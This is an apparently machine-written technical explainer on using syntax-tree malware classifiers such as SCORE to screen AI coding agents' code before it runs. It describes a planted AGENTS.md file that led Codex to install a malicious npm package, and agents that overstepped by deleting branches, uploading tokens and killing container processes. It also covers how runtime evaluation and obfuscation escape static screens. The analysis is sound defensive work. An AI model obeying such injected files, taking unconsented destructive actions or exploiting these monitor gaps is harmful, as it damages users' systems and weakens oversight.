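# Static syntax-tree malware classifiers as a screen for code written by AI coding agents

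## What a pre-execution screen has to decide

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes code and shell commands and can run them itself, on a developer's laptop or a company's servers. Since no person types each command, vendors have begun to put an automatic check in front of the agent. This check, called a pre-execution screen, allows a piece of code, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or a slower check before anything runs. One candidate is the static malware classifier, a tool from antivirus research that reads a script without running it and labels it malicious or benign. Some of these classifiers use the script's syntax tree (a tree showing how the parts of a program nest inside one another) as well as its raw text. Researchers built them to find the malware that attackers use against servers, in languages such as Bash, Python and Perl. Whether they are also useful on a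 coding agent's output depends first on what the screen is meant to catch.

### What agents run, and where a check can sit

An agent sometimes runs a single shell command that lists files, starts the tests or deletes a branch. It may also write a short script to a file and run it with a second command, or fetch code that somebody else wrote, typically by asking a package manager (a program that downloads and installs ready-made libraries) for a package by name. These cases differ in how much code a classifier can read before the command runs. A one-line command is fully visible but contains very little code. The command that starts a script may be just `python` and a filename, so the screen has to open the file to see the code. When the agent asks for a package, the code that needs checking has usually not reached the machine yet.

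Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its check at the edge of a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI's documentation describes several approval policies, including `untrusted`, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, under which it asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox; and `never`, under which it does not ask. The user can answer these requests or, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, hand them to a separate reviewer agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. Because the check is at the sandbox's edge, it never examines a script that does its harm inside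 the sandbox.

Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, applies its checks at different points. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the developer can review those edits later through version control. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The agent could therefore write a harmful script into the project unchecked, but the classifier checks the command that runs it and is meant to judge the script's contents too. Anthropic also checks earlier, by scanning the files and web pages the agent reads for text that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

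Both companies' reviewers are large language models, and their input includes the user's request alongside the proposed action. A syntax-tree classifier could run at the same points, but its input would be the code alone. Its advantage is that it costs less to run. Erdemir, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe such a classifier in *SCORE*, built at Amazon Web Services for Bash, Python and Perl. They reject code language models for this work as too slow and too expensive.

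The older arrangement, where a person approves each command, seems to work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. The company also had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time; the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap is wide. People also write standing rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands through, and many such rules allow every command that begins with `python`, and therefore any Python script.

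### Methods and error rates

Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, an analyst might read a script and notice that it downloads a file and then executes it. Dynamic analysis runs the code, usually in isolation, and observes what it does. The same analyst might run the script in a sealed virtual machine and record which servers it contacts. A signature is a fixed pattern of text or bytes that marks known malware, such as a distinctive function name from a known password-stealing script. Erdemir and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat such a signature by renaming the function. A learned classifier uses internal weights instead of handwritten patterns, and training adjusts those weights until the classifier's outputs match the correct labels on many example scripts. It may then flag a script that isn't in any database if the script is structured like the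 downloaders in the training set.

Four numbers measure how well a screen works. Suppose a screen reads 10,000 scripts, 20 of them malicious, and flags 18 of the malicious scripts and 100 harmless ones.

- The true positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious scripts that it flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign scripts that it wrongly flags, is 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%.
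- Precision, the share of flagged scripts that really are malicious, is 18 out of 118, or about 15%.
- The base rate, the share of all screened scripts that are malicious, is 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%.

The first two depend on the screen and the kind of code it reads. Precision also depends on the base rate. On a collection that was half malware, the same screen would have a precision of about 99%. The Codex snapshot, with 7 refusals in 10,000 actions, gives some idea of how rare harmful actions may be in ordinary use. But a refusal rate is not a base rate, because some of the refused actions may have been harmless and some that went ahead may have been harmful.

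### Four ways to run something harmful

A user may ask the agent for malware, hidden instructions in a file or web page may steer it, it may run malicious code that somebody else wrote, or it may do damage by mistake. How much a malware classifier can help in each case depends on how closely the agent's code resembles the code the classifier was trained on.

Erdemir and colleagues took most of their malicious scripts from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines, and kept those that at least 10 of 64 engines had flagged. They added scripts from a honeypot, a decoy machine left open to attackers. The most common threat types they could identify in the test set were downloaders, which fetch and start other malware, and grayware, a loose term for unwanted programs such as adware. Backdoors, worms and cryptominers came next but were far less common. The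 benign scripts came from newly created cloud machines and popular GitHub repositories.

A person who asks an agent for a keylogger or a cryptominer wants more or less what is in that collection, so this case is the closest match. It is also a case where a reviewer that weighs the user's wishes has a harder time, because the user's wishes are the problem. The Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues write, approves nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requests. That is sensible in a tool meant to protect the user, and it does not show that the reviewer would let malware through, but it does show that the reviewer answers a different question. A malware classifier takes no account of who asked. (The same indifference would block a security tester who has permission to write such a program.)

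Code that an agent writes because of hidden instructions (prompt injection) has no typical form. The instructions might lead the agent to write a downloader that looks like any other, or to send a file of passwords to an outside address, which takes only one ordinary network command. Anthropic gives a similar example and notes that its classifier can block the command without reading the hidden instructions, because sending secrets to an external address conflicts with what the user wanted. That judgment depends on the user's request, which a syntax tree does not contain.

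These classifiers are partly suited to catching malicious code that someone else wrote. The classifier of Erdemir and colleagues flagged some scripts that VirusTotal's engines had passed as benign, including a very short one that fetched an archive, unpacked it and ran the contents with all output suppressed. But Erdemir and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks, which spread malicious code through official distribution channels such as the Python Package Index, and agents do take in strangers' code this way. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* relays an experiment with llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read. Out of 8,265 such files, 120 pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only reported back,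 and within an hour they received a report from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more reports followed, and the records showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in the installations.

Those packages were harmless, but Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes malicious ones that ran their code automatically on installation, through a feature of npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. A screen that reads only the install command would find nothing suspicious. The harmful code can also be in a file that doesn't look like a script. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json`, a configuration file that a code editor processes when the user opens a project folder, which VirusTotal's engines failed to detect for several days.

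Malware classifiers are least suited to catching damage that an agent does by mistake. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and attempting to migrate a production database. In a later case that Anthropic reports, its classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand containers. None of these commands is malware, and each could be routine with the right permission, so a classifier that learned "benign" from ordinary maintenance scripts would probably label them benign. They are harmful because the user didn't consent to them. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages, still let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, it had identified the danger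 correctly but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A classifier that reads only the code can't judge consent, because it doesn't see the user's messages.

Anthropic lists one more source of danger, a model that pursues its own goal, but says it does not currently see this in practice. Such a model could write code in any of the forms above, so its code is not a separate class for a malware classifier.

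### Malicious code and vulnerable code

Malicious code is written to do harm, whereas vulnerable code has a flaw that someone else could exploit later, such as a web form that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the tools for detecting them overlap. Erdemir and colleagues, for example, borrowed one of their methods, which compares programs as graphs, from work motivated by checking whether a program contains a known vulnerability. The two tasks differ in how the training data is labeled. A classifier trained to detect malware has not learned to detect unsafe database queries, so a "benign" verdict from it is no evidence that the code is secure. Malicious code is the more pressing concern just before execution because it may need to run only once to do harm, while a vulnerable script can often run many times without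 incident.

### The planted AGENTS.md file

Real cases don't fit these distinctions neatly, as an incident from October 2026 shows. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, describes an alert on a customer's machine. A coding agent was about to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious, when the company's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The instruction to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files of that name in their projects to give coding agents standing instructions, and agents follow them by design. This one was written to look like ordinary engineering notes.

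Forever Security could not establish how the file arrived. The company demonstrated that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that it is unknown whether an attacker used that route against this customer. It is also unclear what the package would have done on the machine. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows systems, while the planted instructions relied on a macOS program.

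Forever Security says that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of its tests. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that most of those tests used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The 90% is therefore best taken as a measure of how readily Codex followed the file's instructions. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, and that nobody has independently checked the numbers.

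In this incident, hidden instructions directed an agent to someone else's malicious code, so it belongs to two of the four cases. A syntax-tree classifier for Bash, Python and Perl would probably have missed the attack at every step. The planted file was English prose, the install command had the same structure as any harmless install command, and the package was in JavaScript. Looking up the package's name was enough to stop the attack because other researchers had already exposed the campaign. By Forever Security's account, the campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years before that. During that time, a list of known bad names would not have helped, but a classifier able to read the package's own code might have.

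So a syntax-tree classifier is left to screen only scripts that are in a language it can parse, whose text is available before they run, and whose harm lies in the code itself. Whether it can do even that for a coding agent depends on two questions.

Erdemir and colleagues drew on attackers' scripts, cloud machines and GitHub, and did not set out to collect agent-written code. If agents write either malware or everyday scripts in a noticeably different style, the classifier's published error rates may not hold for their code.

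Deliberate obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to recognise, may reduce the classifier's accuracy. Changing names and strings leaves the syntactic structure intact, which is the main reason to expect a syntax-tree classifier to handle obfuscation better than signature matching does. However, the classifier also takes in the raw text, which does change, and its parser treats an encoded block as a single unit without decoding it.

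## Parsing Bash, Python and Perl into features

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a program has to convert a script into numbers before a classifier can label it. Researchers call the result the script's features. The choice of features matters because the network can't learn from anything that the conversion leaves out. This short Python script, which sets a number and prints it, is enough to show the options:

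```
import math
r = 2
print(r)
```

### Bytes, tokens and a tree

The simplest option, which some malware classifiers use, is to feed the script's raw bytes to the network. On disk the script is 27 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The first six in hexadecimal are `69 6d 70 6f 72 74`, which spell `import`. These classifiers need no parser and accept any file, but the bytes don't mark where a word ends, or that `print` is a function and `r` its argument. The network has to learn such patterns from examples.

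A syntax highlighter, the part of a code editor that colours the text, cuts the script into tokens and attaches labels to each according to its role. Leaving out spaces and line breaks, the script has nine tokens:

| Token | Highlighting labels |
|---|---|
| `import` | `meta.statement.import`, `keyword.control.import` |
| `math` | `meta.statement.import`, `meta.generic-name` |
| `r` | `meta.generic-name` |
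| `=` | `keyword.operator.assignment` |
| `2` | `constant.numeric` |
| `print` | `support.function.builtin` |
| `(` | `punctuation.section.arguments.begin` |
| `r` | `meta.function-call.arguments`, `meta.generic-name` |
| `)` | `punctuation.section.arguments.end` |

Erdemir and colleagues give the labels for `import`. The other labels follow a simplified form of the Sublime Text editor's conventions, and their exact wording varies between versions. According to Sublime Text's *Scope Naming*, each label runs from its least specific part to its most specific, so `keyword.control.import` is one kind of `keyword.control`. The name `r` has a different label the second time it appears because it is then inside a function call.

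A parser also works out how the tokens nest. Below is the script's syntax tree, with the type of each node on the left and the text that the node covers on the right:

```
module                     (the whole script)
├─ import_statement        import math
│  └─ dotted_name          math
│     └─ identifier        math
├─ expression_statement    r = 2
│  └─ assignment           r = 2
│     ├─ identifier        r
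│     └─ integer           2
└─ expression_statement    print(r)
   └─ call                 print(r)
      ├─ identifier        print
      └─ argument_list     (r)
         └─ identifier     r
```

Renaming `r` would not change the left-hand column, but neither would changing the last line to call a function that deletes files. A classifier that used only node types could not tell the script with that call from the original, so it also needs some of the text.

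### SCORE's two feature extractors

Erdemir and colleagues published SCORE as a preprint in November 2024 and as a workshop paper in December 2025. The preprint describes two ways of extracting features: SCORE-H, which uses highlighting labels, and SCORE-T, which uses syntax trees. The workshop paper keeps only SCORE-T, which detected somewhat more malware in the preprint's tests.

SCORE-H labels tokens using syntect, a highlighting library that applies Sublime Text's grammars. The labels, called scopes, normally end with the name of the language, as in `keyword.control.import.python`. SCORE-H removes that last part so that the model can apply what it learns from one language to another. It then pairs each token's text with its scopes and passes the pairs on in the order they occur in the script. The preprint describes syntect as the highlighter inside Sublime Text and Visual Studio Code.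 That seems to be a mistake, because syntect's documentation lists neither editor among its users and compares its speed with both. The documentation gives a time of about 1.9 milliseconds for a 30-line file on a 2012 laptop, which would be fast enough for a screen.

SCORE-T parses scripts with tree-sitter, a parser that many code editors use. Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing* explains that it builds a concrete syntax tree rather than an abstract one, with a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. Nodes that the grammar names explicitly, such as `call`, are called named nodes, and a program that skips the others gets something close to an abstract tree. The tree above shows only the 13 named nodes. With `import`, `=` and the two parentheses, it would have 17. Erdemir and colleagues do not say whether they use all the nodes or only the named ones, though this affects how much of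 a long script fits under their node limit.

SCORE-T then gives equivalent nodes one name across languages. It uses a single name for the node that represents a whole script, which is `program` in the Bash grammar, `module` in the Python grammar and `source_file` in the Perl grammar. It does the same for a block of code, which is `block` in Python and `compound_statement` in Perl. The idea comes from earlier research on classifying programs in several languages. Any benefit is probably largest for Perl, because the training set has only 2,084 Perl scripts, against 46,100 in Bash and 26,816 in Python. But Erdemir and colleagues report no test without this step, so its benefit is unknown.

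Renaming nodes also doesn't change the shapes of the trees. In the Bash grammar's test file, which Debian distributes with the parser, the expected tree for `echo hi` is a `command` containing a `command_name` and a `word`. Python's `print("hi")` does much the same thing, but its tree has an expression statement, a call and an argument list, so a table of equivalent names can't turn one tree into the other. Erdemir and colleagues similarly acknowledge that keywords, syntax and usage still leave traces of each script's language.

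Finally, SCORE-T pairs each node with its byte-string, the raw text that belongs to it. This is easy because tree-sitter records where every node starts and ends in the file. For the last line of the example, the model therefore receives something closer to "`call`, with the text `print(r)`" than to `call` alone.

### Traversal order and length limits

One of SCORE's two models reads a list, so something has to flatten the tree first. Depth-first traversal follows each branch to its end before it starts the next. Breadth-first traversal takes all the nodes on one level before it goes down to the next level. For the example tree, the two orders are:

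```
Depth-first:    module, import_statement, dotted_name, identifier,
                expression_statement, assignment, identifier, integer,
                expression_statement, call, identifier,
                argument_list, identifier

Breadth-first:  module, import_statement, expression_statement,
                expression_statement, dotted_name, assignment, call,
                identifier, identifier, integer, identifier,
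                argument_list, identifier
```

Both orders contain the same nodes as long as the whole list fits. If the model could take only four nodes, depth-first order would keep `module` and the three nodes for `import math`, and lose the other two lines. Breadth-first order would keep `module` and one node for each line, but lose the nodes inside each line. The second and third lines would both appear as expression statements, because the nodes that make one an assignment and the other a call are one level further down.

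SCORE-T takes at most 700 nodes per script, each with a byte-string of at most 512 units. The workshop paper by Erdemir and colleagues calls these units tokens, but they are probably bytes, because the model reads text byte by byte. SCORE-H takes at most 2,048 pairs of text and scopes. Erdemir and colleagues chose the limits by experiment, partly to save memory and partly because the model pads short scripts with zeros to a fixed length, and higher limits would add more zeros and dilute the scripts' content.

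Three very short lines produced 13 nodes. At that rate, 700 nodes would cover about 160 lines, and probably fewer in practice because ordinary lines are longer. At three tokens per line, SCORE-H would reach about line 680, or an earlier line if spaces count as tokens. It keeps the pairs in the order of the text, so anything it loses comes from the end of the script.

Many scripts in the collection are far longer than that. Erdemir and colleagues report that 40% of the training files exceed 1.2 megabytes. Even if all 700 nodes came with 512 bytes of text that no other node shared, they would hold 358,400 bytes, less than a third of such a file. (The size figures need some caution. The preprint puts the smallest file in the dataset at 4.2 kilobytes, yet it prints two detected scripts that are only a few lines long.)

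Breadth-first order worked better in the tests. Erdemir and colleagues attribute this to the node limit, because breadth-first order is more likely to include a malicious statement near the end of a long script. The byte-strings may also have helped. If each node includes all the text it covers, the node for `print(r)` keeps that text even when the nodes below it are dropped. The papers don't specify whether higher nodes include their full text or only the lowest nodes do, so anyone rebuilding SCORE would have to decide.

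Breadth-first order also has drawbacks. In the example, it puts `math` right before `r` and `2`, although `math` comes from a different line. It also puts three nodes between `call` and the function name `print`, which are adjacent in depth-first order. A flat list does not record each node's parent, but SCORE's other model, which works on graphs, does. If a script has more than 699 simple commands at the top level, the last ones fall outside the limit in either order.

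A quoted string takes up very few nodes, however long it is, and SCORE-T discards any text beyond the byte-string limit. A 100,000-character string would lose more than 99% of its content.

### What each language leaves open until it runs

All of this assumes that the parser can recover a script's structure from its text, which it can do more fully for some languages than for others.

Bash rewrites a command before it runs it. It replaces variables with their values, splits the results into words, expands patterns such as `*.txt` into lists of files, and inserts the output of any command inside `$( )`. A static parser works on the text as it was before these steps. Take two harmless lines:

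```
tool=date
$tool
```

Bash runs `date`, but the tree for the second line contains only a command whose name is a variable. A reader can find the value one line up here, but if it came from a file or a web request, it would not be in the script at all. The tree can omit even more with `eval`, which joins its arguments into a new command and runs it. The parser represents this only as a command called `eval` with some arguments.

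A Bash parser also does not parse code in another language embedded in a command. In `python3 -c 'print(2)'`, the Python program is a single quoted string, so the Bash tree contains its text but has no node for the call to `print`. Coding agents can run Python this way without writing it to a file, and a screen that parsed the command only as Bash would miss the program's structure.

A Bash grammar is partly guesswork, even for syntax that doesn't depend on run time. In *Allow special characters in bare word arguments*, an early note on the tree-sitter grammar, Brunsfeld says he inferred some of its rules by experimenting with Bash, such as when a closing brace may appear inside an unquoted word. In `echo 1 \ 2 \ 3`, each backslash escapes the space after it, so Bash reads the second argument as a space followed by a 2, but the grammar's test file expects three plain numbers. A difference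 this small would hardly change a classifier's verdict, but it shows that the tree is the grammar writer's reconstruction of what Bash does.

Python is the easiest of the three to parse. Running a Python program cannot change how the rest of its file is parsed, so a parser can determine the structure of the whole file before the program runs. Old scripts need not be a problem either, because an older tree-sitter grammar for Python, as listed on Hackage, includes a rule for the Python 2 `print` statement, which Python 3 dropped.

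A syntax tree doesn't show the structure of code that Python runs from a string. For `exec("print(2)")`, the tree contains a call to `exec` with a string argument, but no call to `print`. A program can also assemble the string from pieces, or compute a module's name and then import it. The call to `exec` still appears in the tree, and a classifier may learn to treat it as a warning sign. It is a weak sign because Python's standard library uses `exec` to generate routine code for data classes.

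Perl is the hardest case, because a Perl program can change how Perl reads the rest of that program. Adam Kennedy, who wrote a static parser for Perl, conjectured that no such parser could ever be complete. Jeffrey Kegler, the developer of another parser, turned the conjecture into a proof in 2008. The argument starts from an ambiguous line, here simplified from one by Randal Schwartz:

```
f / 2 ; # / ;
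```

If `f` is a function that takes no arguments, the line divides its result by 2, and everything after `#` is a comment. If `f` does take arguments, the first slash opens a search pattern that ends at the second slash, and the line passes the result of that search to `f`. Parsing the line correctly therefore depends on how the program declares `f`, but Perl can run some of a program's code while still reading the file, and that code can make the declaration.

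Suppose this early code runs a computation and, once it finishes, declares `f` as a function that takes no arguments. To always read the line correctly, a parser would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every computation (the halting problem), so no parser can parse every Perl program correctly. In a simpler case, the early code chooses at random how to declare `f`, and the same file can have a different structure each time it runs.

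Kegler himself plays down the practical importance of unparseable Perl in *Perl and Parsing 11* (2011), where he writes that every known example is contrived and that nobody has shown a practical downside. That is reassuring for ordinary Perl, but less so for malware, whose writers have no reason to produce code that tools can read.

Less exotic ambiguities do occur in ordinary code. A pair of curly braces in Perl can enclose either a block of code or a hash, which is a table of keys and values. Kegler's *Parsing Perl 2* (2010) notes that even well-informed programmers can write ambiguous braces by accident and that Perl gives them no warning. A plus sign before the braces, or a semicolon just inside them, resolves the ambiguity for all three parsers he compares. Without such a mark, the static parser's interpretation determines whether the classifier receives a code node or a data node.

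Modern Perl Books' *How to Parse Perl 5 on the JVM* (2010) answers Kegler's argument for people who want to run Perl. A Perl implementation needs to know how many arguments `f` takes only when it reaches that line, so it can wait until then to look up the declaration. According to the same post, a syntax highlighter might still get the line wrong. SCORE-H relies on a syntax highlighter, and SCORE-T has to choose one tree before anything runs, so neither can postpone the lookup.

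Perl is unlikely to change to suit such tools. *Which edges cases could perl shed to make it easier to parse?* (2018) describes a workshop where Perl programmers discussed a slightly smaller Perl that other programs could parse statically. One obstacle was how much of CPAN, the public library of Perl modules, would stop working. Modules also make scripts harder to parse, because when a script loads one, Perl runs the module's code before it reads the next line. A correct reading of the script may therefore depend on files that the screen doesn't have.

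If the parser misreads one line, probably only a few of the nodes given to the classifier change, and the byte-strings still contain the original text. Erdemir and colleagues report slightly lower accuracy on Perl than on Bash or Python, which they attribute to the small number of Perl scripts in training. They did not measure how often the parser misreads Perl.

### Code that does not parse

Tree-sitter was made for editors, where code is usually unfinished, so it returns a tree even when a serious syntax error would stop a compiler. According to Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax*, text that the parser does not recognise goes into an `ERROR` node, while the rest of the tree has its usual nodes. When the parser can repair the code by adding a token, it inserts a `MISSING` node, which covers no text. In an example from the documentation of treesitter.r, a package that makes the parser available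 in R, the line `while (a > b)` has no loop body. The parser returns a complete `while` statement with an empty, missing name as the body.

A classifier therefore always has something to label, even if the file is half-written or the screen has picked the wrong grammar for it. A screen can detect such cases by checking the syntax tree for errors. In the editor Neovim, for example, the parser's interface has a function that reports whether a node is an error or contains one (documented in *treesitter.txt*), and calling it on the top node checks the whole script. Erdemir and colleagues do not say how many of their scripts produced errors, or whether SCORE treats error nodes differently.

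Checking for parse errors would catch a Python file parsed as Bash far more reliably than a misread line of Perl. If the parser mistakes a search pattern for a division, the tree contains no error because both readings are valid Perl.

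## Choosing a model that turns features into a verdict

After a parser turns a script into a tree, a model uses the tree to score how likely the script is to be malicious. Whoever runs the screen picks a threshold, and the screen flags every script that scores above it. The simplest models only count pieces of the tree. More complex ones also use the nodes' order, text or connections, and most take longer to run.

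### Counting short sequences of nodes

In 2018, Fass, Krawczyk and colleagues, in *JaSt*, described a detector for malicious JavaScript that ignores names and text altogether. It lists the node types in a script's tree, slides a window of four nodes along the list, and counts how often each sequence of four (a 4-gram) occurs. The same method works on a harmless two-line Python script:

```
a = 1
b = 2
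```

JaSt lists children before their parents, so the list for this script is:

```
identifier, integer, assignment, expression_statement,
identifier, integer, assignment, expression_statement, module
```

Nine nodes give six windows, and one 4-gram occurs twice:

| 4-gram | Count |
|---|---|
| identifier, integer, assignment, expression_statement | 2 |
| integer, assignment, expression_statement, identifier | 1 |
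| assignment, expression_statement, identifier, integer | 1 |
| expression_statement, identifier, integer, assignment | 1 |
| integer, assignment, expression_statement, module | 1 |

JaSt then scales the counts into a vector of length 1, so that long scripts don't get larger numbers than short ones. The 2 becomes about 0.71 and each 1 about 0.35. JaSt also merges JavaScript's 69 node types into 19, which would allow 130,321 4-grams. Only 2,457 occurred in the data, so each script becomes a list of 2,457 numbers, most of them zero.

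A random forest turns this list into a score. It consists of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the value for a certain 4-gram is above 0.1. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the scripts, and the forest combines their answers. JaSt's forest has 500 trees, and Fass and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.29 as the best trade-off between missed malware and false alarms.

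Like any features made only of node types, the counts can't distinguish a harmless function call from a harmful one with the same structure. They also lose most of the order in which nodes appear. If a script downloads a file on line 5 and runs it on line 60, no 4-gram covers both lines, so the forest can only learn that both structures occur somewhere in the script.

Fass and colleagues tested JaSt, which ignores names, on malicious email attachments from 2017. Attackers had sent these in waves of files that differed only in the names of functions and variables. All the files in a wave had the same tree, so JaSt had to give them the same verdict. It detected every file in most of the large waves, but in June it labelled four waves benign and so missed 2,195 of the month's 4,987 malicious files. When the researchers instead drew their training files at random from the whole period, JaSt detected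 99.46% of the malicious files and recognised 99.48% of the benign ones. The detection figure is probably inflated, because a random draw can put files from the same wave into both the training set and the test set.

Fass, Backes and Stock (2019), in *JStap*, tested whether a classifier does better with more information. They compared tokens, syntax trees, and three graphs that add control flow (which statements run under which conditions), data flow (which statements use a value that another one sets), or both. Two fragments from their paper show what a tree adds to a list of tokens:

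```
for(i = 0; i < 5; i++)
if(i == 1) j = 2;k--;
```

The two fragments each have 13 tokens, with the same types (keyword, punctuation, identifier and so on) in the same order, but a parser gives them different trees. With 4-gram counts, the tree version of JStap classified 99.38% of files correctly and the token version 99.08%. Adding control or data flow brought no further gain.

JaSt wrongly flagged about 2.1% of the benign files in this larger collection, compared with 0.4% for the tree version of JStap, but JaSt caught slightly more malware. Fass and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the way JaSt merges node types, giving `for` and `if` the same name.

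Their best single result, 99.44%, came from pairing each token with its text and counting the pairs. When they counted sequences of these pairs instead, the false positive rate rose to 20% because the sequences were too specific to individual files. For example, exact matching treats `logs.tar` and `logs2.tar` as unrelated strings.

### Learned vectors and the PowerShell studies

A neural network can avoid this problem by learning embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items. Training tends to give similar numbers to items that appear in similar contexts. Rusak, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2018), in *POSTER*, learned embeddings for the node types of PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. Their training adjusts the numbers so that a formula can calculate a parent node's embedding from those of its children, and so that the formula fits clearly worse when some of the children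 have the wrong type. After training on 10,000 small pieces of tree, the embedding for `try` statements was close to the one for `catch` clauses. The embedding for `for` loops was close to the one for `do-while` loops. Rusak and colleagues had expected it to be close to the one for `foreach` loops too, but it was not.

The poster also includes an experiment without embeddings. A random forest sorted malicious scripts into eight malware families with 85% accuracy, using only the depth of each tree and its number of nodes. Scripts from one family may share a template, which would make this result weaker support for syntax trees. Every script was malicious, so the experiment did not test whether the model could tell malware from ordinary scripts. Rusak and colleagues left that for later work.

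Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models*, did train on both malicious and benign scripts. They used CodeBERT, a language model already trained on a large collection of code and accompanying English text. It splits text into pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each token an embedding that depends on the tokens around it. The researchers labelled each command and parameter with its type in the syntax tree and continued CodeBERT's training on the resulting text, using at most 400 tokens per script. Half of their 4,000 scripts were malicious, including cryptojacking scripts, which mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

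The model detected 96.6% of the malicious scripts with the tree labels and 93.6% without them, but the lower figure may be a misprint. Varlioglu and colleagues report a precision of 96.1% and an F1 score of 96.3% for both versions. The F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is the true positive rate, the share of malicious scripts detected. A true positive rate of 93.6% would give an F1 score of 94.8%. A rate of 96.6% would match the published F1 score, but it would also mean that the tree labels made no difference.

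### SCORE's sequential model

SCORE also combines node types with text, but it uses a network that Erdemir and colleagues designed to detect malware. Their sequential model takes the flattened tree and first embeds each node name and each byte.

The model then applies convolutions. Each one slides a small filter along a sequence and produces a high number wherever the sequence resembles a pattern the filter has learned. For the byte-strings, the model has 64 filters that cover 16 bytes at a time, 128 that cover 32 bytes and 192 that cover 128 bytes. A filter that had learned to respond to the 16-byte command `tar -xf logs.tar` would probably also respond to `tar -xf data.tar`, whereas counting exact strings would treat the two as unrelated.

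The two versions of the SCORE paper differ on the filters for node names. The workshop paper lists six sets, three with widths from 1 to 3 and three with widths from 6 to 18. Erdemir and colleagues write in the preprint that the tree version uses only the three wider sets, because the narrow ones suit the dotted labels of a syntax highlighter. Anyone rebuilding the model would have to try both configurations.

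The outputs of the filters go through a highway layer, which mixes its input with a transformed version of it:

```
y = H(x) · T(x) + x · C(x)
```

Here *x* is the input and *H(x)* is the transformed version. *T(x)* sets how much of *H(x)* to pass on, and *C(x)* sets how much of *x* to pass on. If *x* is 2, *H(x)* is 10, *T(x)* is 0.25 and *C(x)* is 0.75, the output is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Letting part of the input through unchanged makes networks with many layers easier to train.

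The model then joins the results for the node name and the byte-string end to end into a single vector for each node, called the joint embedding.

So far the model has found only local patterns. To connect distant ones, it uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which goes through the joint embeddings one by one and updates a memory at each node:

```
new memory = f · old memory + i · new information
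```

The network calculates *f* and *i*, both between 0 and 1, from the current node and its own previous output. A high *f* preserves the old memory, and a high *i* adds more from the current node. If one node downloads a file and another runs it hundreds of positions later, the memory can still contain a trace of the download, whereas JaSt's 4-grams can't link nodes that far apart. SCORE's LSTM is bidirectional: a second copy processes the list in reverse, so the output for each node reflects the nodes both before and after it.

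An attention module combines these outputs, typically by giving each position a weight and adding up the weighted outputs, so a few suspicious nodes can outweigh hundreds of routine ones. A final layer converts the combined output into an estimated probability that the script is malicious.

During training, a formula called binary cross-entropy measures how wrong these probabilities are:

```
L = −(1/N) · Σ [ yᵢ · log(ŷᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − ŷᵢ) ]
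```

*N* is the number of scripts, *yᵢ* is 1 if script *i* is malicious and 0 if it is benign, and *ŷᵢ* is the model's output. For a malicious script, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce *L*, so confident mistakes have the most influence. A missed malicious script and an equally confident false alarm add the same amount, which may not be what the user of a screen wants. The user can still shift the balance between these errors after training by changing the threshold.

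### SCORE's graph model

SCORE's second model keeps the tree as a graph and starts with one vector per node, made from the node's name and text. It then runs five rounds of message passing, in which each node's vector changes in response to its neighbours:

```
message from j to i = f_message(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)
new hᵢ = f_node(hᵢ, sum of all messages to i)
```

The vectors of the two nodes are *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, *eᵢⱼ* is a vector for the connection between them, and both functions are small neural networks. After one round, a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours. In the tree for `print(r)`, the names `print` and `r` are three steps apart, so information from one can reach the other in three rounds if messages travel both up and down the tree. The `math` in the first line of that script is six steps from the `r` in the second, so five rounds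 are not enough.

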